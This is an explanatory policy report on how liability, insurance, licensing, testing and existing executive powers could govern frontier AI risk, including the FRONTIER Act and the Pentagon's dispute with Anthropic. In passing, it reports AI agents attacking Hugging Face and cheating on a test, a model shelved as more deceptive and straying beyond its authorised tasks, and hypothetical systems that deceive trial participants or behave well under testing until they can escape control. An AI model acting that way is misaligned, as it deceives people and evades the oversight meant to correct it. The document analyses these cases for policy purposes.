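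- Structural separation would forbid one company from owning both the cloud service and the businesses that depend on it.

These rules deal with market power and would do little to stop a cyberattack or a loss of control. They might help indirectly if smaller companies could then offer hospitals cheaper security tools, and they would ease the concentration that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. They also conflict somewhat with safety, because a utility normally has to serve anyone who pays, while a cloud company may need to turn away a customer who seems to be training a dangerous model. The rules would need a clear exception for such cases, which cloud companies might use to exclude competitors.

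### The company that cannot pay

A company that could cause more harm than it is worth has less reason to fear a lawsuit, because a court cannot make it pay more than it has. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed that it will ignore any liability beyond its assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this result to AI start-ups.

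Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected payment is at most

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

The company therefore faces only 5 percent of the cost of the risk. If a safety programme would cost $200 million a year and halve the chance of disaster, society would gain $500 million from it and the company only $25 million. A company that cared only about money would not pay for it. Its decision would be the same if the disaster were ten times as large, because it would go bankrupt either way.

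More valuable companies have more to lose, so one worth $500 billion would face half the expected harm in this example instead of a twentieth. Executives have other reasons to prevent a disaster, including their reputations and their own survival. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies take less care when bankruptcy would protect them.

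### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known proposal for extending liability to catastrophic risks. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in American law: an injured person usually has to prove negligence, and courts tightly limit punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). He would apply strict liability and allow much larger punitive damages. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he again argued for changes that would make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks.

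Weil would make companies pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The victims' injuries are small enough for the company to pay for, but the deception suggests that the system could have done far worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore argues that ordinary damages are inadequate. A court would add punitive damages for the disaster that the company had risked. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious candidate for such damages, although a court would first have to decide whether agents that cheat on a test are likely to do something much worse.

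In the earlier example, the company escapes liability for $950 million of expected harm a year, so damages for near misses must average the same amount per year. If it has a 10 percent chance of a near miss each year, damages must be $9.5 billion per near miss, which it can pay. If the chance is 1 percent, they must be $95 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. The scheme can charge this company for the full risk only if near misses are at least 19 times as common as catastrophes.

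Awards of this size would probably face a constitutional challenge. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be acceptable. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $9.5 billion would be 950 times the loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this objection and adds that the awards would send companies a noisy signal. Juries would have to estimate how closely a small accident is related to a catastrophe that has never happened, and a company could not easily predict the award or learn from it which precautions to take. A legislature could make awards more predictable by setting a formula, but it would have to make the same estimates.

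Companies might also prevent embarrassing small incidents without reducing the larger danger. Some dangers may give no warning, because an AI system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

### Compulsory insurance and shared cover

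Another remedy is to require AI companies by law to buy insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster charges riskier companies more, so they pay for their risk every year instead of only after an accident. The requirement is necessary because a company that couldn't pay a court judgment gains little by insuring against losses it would never cover. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they create. Companies also have to be liable for those costs, because insurers don't charge for losses they would never have to cover.

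Suppose the company in the example had to buy $100 billion of insurance on top of its own $50 billion. At a fair price the premium would be $100 million a year, so the company would bear $150 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. That would triple its incentive to prevent harm but still leave 85 percent of the risk to everyone else. The policy would also be enormous, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. If they charged every developer the same premium, the insurance would give developers no added incentive to be safer.

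American nuclear reactor operators share the cost of serious accidents. Each buys private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common fund. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the operators are not liable for damage beyond that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a related system for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only developers would be liable, so victims would not have to work out whether the developer or the customer was to blame. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter rules.

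A shared fund does more for victims than for safety. Suppose ten AI companies each promised to pay $20 billion if any of them caused a disaster. The other nine would add $180 billion to whatever the responsible company could pay, but that company would still lose no more than its $50 billion. The safety benefit would come from the other nine, which would have a reason to demand precautions from a careless rival. But AI companies may be unwilling to let rivals inspect their models, and competition law might limit how closely they could cooperate. The cap on liability is also a subsidy, since victims must bear losses above the cap or depend on the government for help.

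*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the largest losses and charge developers a fee based on their risk. A government can survive a loss that would bankrupt every insurer, and the United States already supports private insurance against terrorism. An accurate fee would give developers a clearer incentive than occasional punitive damages. But officials would have to estimate probabilities that nobody can estimate now, and developers would press them to keep the fee low.

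### Which harms ordinary law can reach

The table applies these arguments to different kinds of harm under American law as it stands, without the proposed repairs.

| Harm | How well ordinary law works | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous driving by a driverless car | Well | A regulator can see the mistake and change the operator's permit |
| A faulty AI tool that injures a patient | Fairly well | The victim, the hospital and the maker are usually known |
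| An attack by a developer's own agents | Unclear until courts rule | The developer is known, but its legal duties are in dispute |
| A crime committed with a closed model | Poorly | The victim must show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented it |
| A crime committed with an open-weight model | Very poorly | The criminal can remove the safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the model |
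| A disaster that costs more than the developer is worth | Poorly | The developer pays only part of the loss |
| Human extinction or the collapse of the courts | Not at all | Nobody could sue or enforce a judgment |

Liability also misses harm that a company causes by speeding up its competitors. If one developer releases a powerful model and a competitor cuts back on safety to catch up, a court is unlikely to make the first developer pay for the competitor's accident.

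In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls the largest harms "practically non-compensable". These include extinction, any disaster that destroys the legal system, and smaller disasters that no insurance policy could cover, such as one that kills a million people. Government insurance might help with the smaller disasters, but not with extinction, because the government would be unable to pay too. If a danger of extinction gave no warning, a government would have to act before the harm occurred, through testing, conditions on release or limits on development.

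## Can testing, licensing and the power to block a model become ordinary regulation?

A lawsuit comes too late to stop a catastrophe, so a government that fears one needs a way to act beforehand. Officials can already ground an unsafe airliner or refuse to approve a drug under ordinary statutes, without emergency decrees, and some proposals would give them similar powers over AI. The mildest laws only make a company publish its own safety tests. Stricter ones would have outsiders test the model, let the government block a model it judges too dangerous, or require official approval before any release.

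### State disclosure laws

The main American laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Large developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model at release. They must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, while New York and Illinois can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations.

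These laws let a company decide how much risk is acceptable and later loosen its plan, as long as it publishes the change. But a published plan gives prosecutors something to enforce. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack already relies partly on the claim that OpenAI broke its own policies, and companies will make more commitments of this kind under disclosure laws.

Stricter state bills have mostly failed. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The bills that became law are modest and mirror what AI companies already do, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. They therefore do more to stop companies from abandoning good practices than to make them adopt better ones. That is still useful, because a company might otherwise cut back on testing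 to keep up with a rival.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

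Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents and test such a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can then ask the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is a strong power, but it came from a law that European legislators debated for three years, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Its main weakness is its limited reach. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop people elsewhere from using it, and the duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they do little about a model that its developer uses only internally.

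### Voluntary review and voluntary restraint

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models, mainly for threats to national security and cybersecurity. Issuing the order was faster than passing a law through Congress, but the order does not make companies wait for approval.

Critics have complained that these reviews have no written standards and no appeal. A voluntary scheme can therefore protect companies less than a compulsory one, because a good statute specifies what officials may demand and where a company can contest their decision.

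OpenAI has proposed outside evaluation that would also leave the final decision with the developer, since the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The proposal would work only if companies sometimes hold back a model when nobody can force them to.

In September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

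OpenAI's decision to give up a flagship release in a highly competitive market supports the case for voluntary restraint. The company acted on tests that no government had required, and it knew more about the model than any regulator did.

But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and senators were discussing a law that would let the government block models. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that was running out of money, or that had no replacement almost ready, might have decided differently. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model internally. And although the public learns when a company holds a model back, it doesn't learn which models other companies released that the same standard would have blocked.

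### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now thinks they are no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued that earlier legislation would probably have missed the real dangers because nobody knew what form they would take. He thinks Mythos Preview changed this by showing that AI models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps loss of control not long after.

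Amodei wants outside experts to test the most capable models for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

If tests show that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. It could not use this power for any other purpose, such as punishing a company for its politics. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

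Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's best models and be free to publish its disagreements.

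The framework offers lawmakers several ways to prevent favouritism. Under one option, the agency could act only on specific grounds: a missing report, an unqualified or biased evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding by the company or the evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. Officials could not act on their own opinion of the model. Another would require the agency to sue, so that a judge decides whether to stop the model. If danger were imminent, the agency could act at once, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

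These limits would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company, but they would also give the evaluator great influence. Under the first option, officials who spotted a danger that the evaluator had missed could do nothing if the company had filed all its reports. Companies would therefore have an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator, much as banks looked for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and sometimes assign them to companies at random.

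Anthropic also wants governments to invest in resilience against cyberattacks and biological attacks, which brings it closer to Kapoor and Narayanan than its support for blocking models might suggest. Those investments would help even if a dangerous model came from a company the rules didn't cover.

Amodei thinks stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps fairly soon, if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. He gives severe biological risks as one possible reason, since attackers would have a large advantage over defenders. But he doesn't say what evidence would justify stronger measures or what they would be. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about Thompson's essay also applies here, because people asked to accept the first set of powers can't tell how far the next set would go.

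### Cars, airplanes and drugs

Amodei compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, but American law does not regulate all three the same way. New airplanes and drugs need government approval first. Carmakers certify for themselves that their new cars meet federal standards, and regulators can order a recall if the cars don't.

The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure. A model they can only block goes on sale unless they act, while one that needs their approval stays off the market until they do, so every delay falls on the company and its customers. AI companies release new models every few months, whereas new drugs, as Amodei himself complains, typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process.

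Anthropic cites the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the precedent for its proposal, but its detailed framework is closer to the rules for cars. Evaluators would regularly review a company's risk reports, but the company would not need a certificate for each new model. The government would step in after finding a violation. This is a sensible compromise while tests are unreliable, but a company could still release a dangerous model that no one outside it had examined.

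Aviation also shows what can go wrong when regulators depend on the industry's knowledge. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. It did not fully understand the plane's flight-control system, which pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would depend on companies even more, because they have far less experience with AI than the FAA has with aircraft, and AI changes faster.

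### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The most detailed federal plan is a House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license testers instead of models. It would require only the largest developers to hire a licensed tester, namely companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

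The tester would assess the company, including its internal use of models, at least every six months. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This cost-benefit test requires probabilities that nobody can yet estimate. It might also allow a large risk if the expected benefits were enormous.

If the tester found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then proceed in two steps:

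1. A provisional order could restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need a new finding based on current facts each time.

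Together, the two orders could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal, which is about how long open-weight models take to catch up, according to the shorter estimates. An order could cover development and internal use, so it could apply to a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

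The bill would also limit the president. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An export-control order like the one of June 2026 would be unenforceable if officials issued it for that reason. They might get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as a foreign policy concern.

Three parts of the bill weaken its protections. First, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending," so under a literal reading, a risk that exists today would count as imminent even if the disaster might be years away. Second, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published its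 testing methods, which gives the department a reason not to publish them. Third, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to decide whether the law was constitutional.

### Where the federal proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act followed a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft is 269 pages long. The draft would also create licensed testers, but it would not give officials an emergency power comparable to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

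In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that their plan would also let the government block unsafe models. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a later Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan.

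In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's June framework had given lawmakers a range of options, and the leaked draft included some of the lightest. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court before blocking a model.

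| Proposal | Who tests | What would justify a block | Who may block | Standard of proof | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Licensed private organisations | Breaking the act's rules | Courts, at the request of attorneys general | Proof of a violation | Bars state laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary | A preliminary finding, then a written one | Bars new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |
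| Senate duty-of-care draft (September) | In dispute | The government deems a model unsafe | The government, and companies could challenge it in court | Undecided | Bars enforcement of state laws on some AI risks |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Evaluators without a licence | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Evidence that convinces the court | Overrides some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

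The Great American AI Act's effect on state law has been as contentious as the power to block a model. The policy researcher Charlie Bullock called the Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The draft also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

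According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's narrower clause targets the three state disclosure laws by name. A forum essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill would displace those laws even though the bill itself might not survive review. It also points out that the Act drops the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a dangerous incident to the government. Anthropic's June framework took a better position, that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures the framework proposes.

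Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. He also blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. In October the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own framework.

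Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee while members planned for the new Congress in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before then. The new Congress may be more willing to act, but Trump said in September that existing powers are enough, so he might veto a bill.

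### How good would the tests have to be?

Regulators can use a power to block models well only if they have good evidence about the models' risks. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan needs has yet to be developed, including definitions of the risk thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments.

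Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. If developers release 200 models and 10 are dangerous, the test will catch nine of the dangerous models and fail 19 of the 190 safe ones. Officials would then block 28 models, about two thirds of which are safe.

Officials could do better by testing the 28 failed models again. If the second test is equally accurate and makes different mistakes, it will fail about eight dangerous models and only about two safe ones. This is a good reason for a short halt followed by a closer look, as in the FRONTIER Act. But the second test must be independent of the first. Both tests will make the same mistakes if they rely on the same questions, or if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

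*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Cantwell wants the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Unlike private evaluators, the laboratories have classified knowledge of weapons. Private evaluators may find it easier to hire AI specialists and are harder for a president to pressure, but the companies that pay them can pressure them. The FRONTIER Act would add to this problem by shielding licensed testers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to foresee, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

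Amodei also argues that regulators often know too little to make good rules. He writes that even when Anthropic sets requirements for itself, a fixed list is likely to direct most of the effort to things that turn out not to matter, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy in weeks, but Congress may take years to change a law. Legislators can partly solve this by setting the goal in a statute and letting an agency update the tests. The FRONTIER Act would do this for company safety plans by having officials set minimum requirements and review them at least once a year.

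The same bill is less flexible about which models it covers. Officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic suggests eventually deciding which models to cover by what they can do. That would be more accurate, but a company might not know whether the rules applied until it had trained the model.

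### Large companies and open models

Rules often favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers. It is fair to suspect that proposals written by AI companies would do the same. But both Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act put their heaviest duties on large companies, so a start-up would avoid most of the cost. However, a small developer could still build a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this case, because its emergency orders could reach any developer that passes the computation threshold, whatever its revenue.

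Open-weight models are a harder problem because nobody can recall them after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would cover modified copies and people who knowingly act together with the developer, but not a stranger who had downloaded the model independently. Officials would also have trouble enforcing an order against a Chinese developer with no staff or property in the United States.

The case for requiring approval before release is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the government can stop open-weight models only before they are released. It could limit the burden by requiring approval only for models that show a high level of ability in tests. Even then, the rule would bind American developers, while people could still download foreign models. The rule would make more sense if other countries adopted it too, or if no foreign model were close in ability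 to the one under review.

### Would a licence violate the First Amendment?

American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing films. The censor had to prove that a film was unlawful and could block it only briefly before a court ruled. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

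Judges have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, some judges treated source code as speech. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A government could make the same argument about a model that writes working cyberattacks.

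Whether these powers can become ordinary regulation probably depends on what the rule restricts. Selling access to a closed model is a service, and governments routinely regulate services. Publishing weights looks more like publishing code, so the constitutional objection is stronger for open-weight models, where approval before release would be most useful. A requirement to get a licence before publishing AI research papers would be most vulnerable to that objection, but none of the four federal proposals includes one.

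If courts applied the film rules to AI models, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders might fail. The secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing, but the secretary's own department would hold the hearing, and a company could wait 45 days without ordinary court review. Anthropic's option of going to a judge first would be much safer legally. Congress could also keep the secretary's quick order and require a court to review it within a few days.

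Even disclosure laws could be found unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because those parts forced the companies to state opinions on controversial subjects. A rule that requires a developer to publish test results seems easier to defend than one that requires it to give its opinion on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

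## What powers can the US government already use against an AI model, and what happened when it used them?

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let officials block a dangerous AI model. Older laws give presidents power over parts of the AI industry, and in 2026 the Trump administration used three of them against Anthropic and threatened to use a fourth. In February and March the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use its models, but in June the Commerce Department wanted the company to cut off people's access to them.

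The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys these laws and concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Some of the laws could still support parts of such a system.

### The Defense Production Act

A president can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to promote "the national defense". Congress has widened the meaning of that phrase several times since 1950, and it now includes energy production, disaster preparation and the protection of critical infrastructure such as computer networks. Three parts of the act remain:

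- Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III pays for loans, purchases and subsidies that help companies expand production.
- Title VII lets the president demand information from companies. It also shields companies from antitrust suits over agreements that the president has approved.

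President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in his 2023 order on AI to make developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected their weights, and what their safety tests found. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched a law about producing goods, but conceded that the act plausibly covers demands for information. The Institute for Law & AI thought the legal objections were weak, but noted that officials had mostly used this power for one-off industry surveys, whereas Biden wanted developers to keep reporting indefinitely.

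President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that he gave up a way of collecting safety test results that his officials could have used after Mythos.

### Could the Pentagon have compelled Anthropic?

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

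Hegseth made two threats at that meeting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

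The day after the meeting, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzed what the law would allow. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but he thought the government had a real case on some points. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, and his answer depended on exactly what the Pentagon demanded.

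If the Pentagon only wanted its orders filled first, settled law would allow it, because agencies regularly use Title I of the Defense Production Act to get priority on products that a company already sells.

A demand for the same model without the contractual restrictions is harder to judge. The government could argue that it wants an existing product on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions seem necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone, so the Pentagon is asking for a new product. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, though the department can override them. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad language on allocation gave the government a slightly stronger case.

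The Pentagon would have had the weakest case if it had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a federal magistrate refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, although the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression.

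The threat could work even if Hegseth lost these arguments. Refusing an order under the DPA can be a crime, so a company would probably obey under protest and challenge the order in court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that officials can often get what they want just by having the power. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth carried out his other threat.

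Hegseth's proposed use of the DPA would have removed limits on an AI model. The act suits that purpose better than it suits safety, because presidents have used it mainly to increase supplies of goods, such as masks and ventilators during the pandemic. The Institute for Law & AI says officials might use it for safety by allocating scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or by ordering a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act's Title I and thinks it unlikely.

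The act also expires periodically, and Congress has lately been extending it a few months at a time. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and Congress then extended it to 30 January and again to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December, according to the August text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September.

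In early December the act was therefore due to lapse within days unless Congress extended it again. A lapse would end the powers that Biden used and Hegseth threatened to use, but not the antitrust protection for approved agreements, which has no expiry date. AI companies that wanted to slow down together could still use that protection if the president approved.

### Emergency economic powers

Under the National Emergencies Act, the president alone decides whether to declare a national emergency, and Congress has never defined the term. A declaration lets the president use powers in other laws. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which applies when a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country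 or its nationals.

Biden also used IEEPA in his 2023 order, which required the Commerce Department to make cloud computing companies identify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, relying on the national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. This part of the order was less controversial than the reporting rule for American developers.

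The Institute for Law & AI thinks a president could go further and require American companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether that includes a model's weights. The law is also a poor fit for loss of control, because it requires a threat from abroad, and an American developer could lose control of its own system in an American data centre.

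Congress rarely manages to end an emergency, so the courts are the more important check. By February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein connects that ruling with the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. He thinks the doctrine would also make it harder for officials to read broad powers into the Defense Production Act.

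The tariff ruling probably matters less for a narrow order. IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions, so its wording fairly clearly supports an order against selling one model to a hostile government. Using the same law to create a licensing system for the whole AI industry would risk the objection that defeated the tariffs.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in an emergency. That might include data centres, though courts might not accept this reading. No president has used the provision, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

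### Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Congress wrote the supply chain laws to stop people from tampering with the government's equipment. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic. One, a defence procurement statute known as section 3252, defines supply chain risk fairly narrowly. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines it more broadly and lets an agency exclude a product from its own systems and its contractors' work. The agency must normally give the company notice and a chance to respond, but it can act first in urgent cases. Neither law lets officials take a product off the public market.

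On 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made a formal finding of risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

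Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) lists the Pentagon's reasons, which came mostly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses of Claude, and it could change the model's safeguards and weights. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

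Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress allows challenges under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic has no back door into models the military is running, and that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin thought officials' behaviour contradicted this, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it and was discussing work with its newer model,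 Mythos. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* notes that Lin is a Biden appointee.

The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

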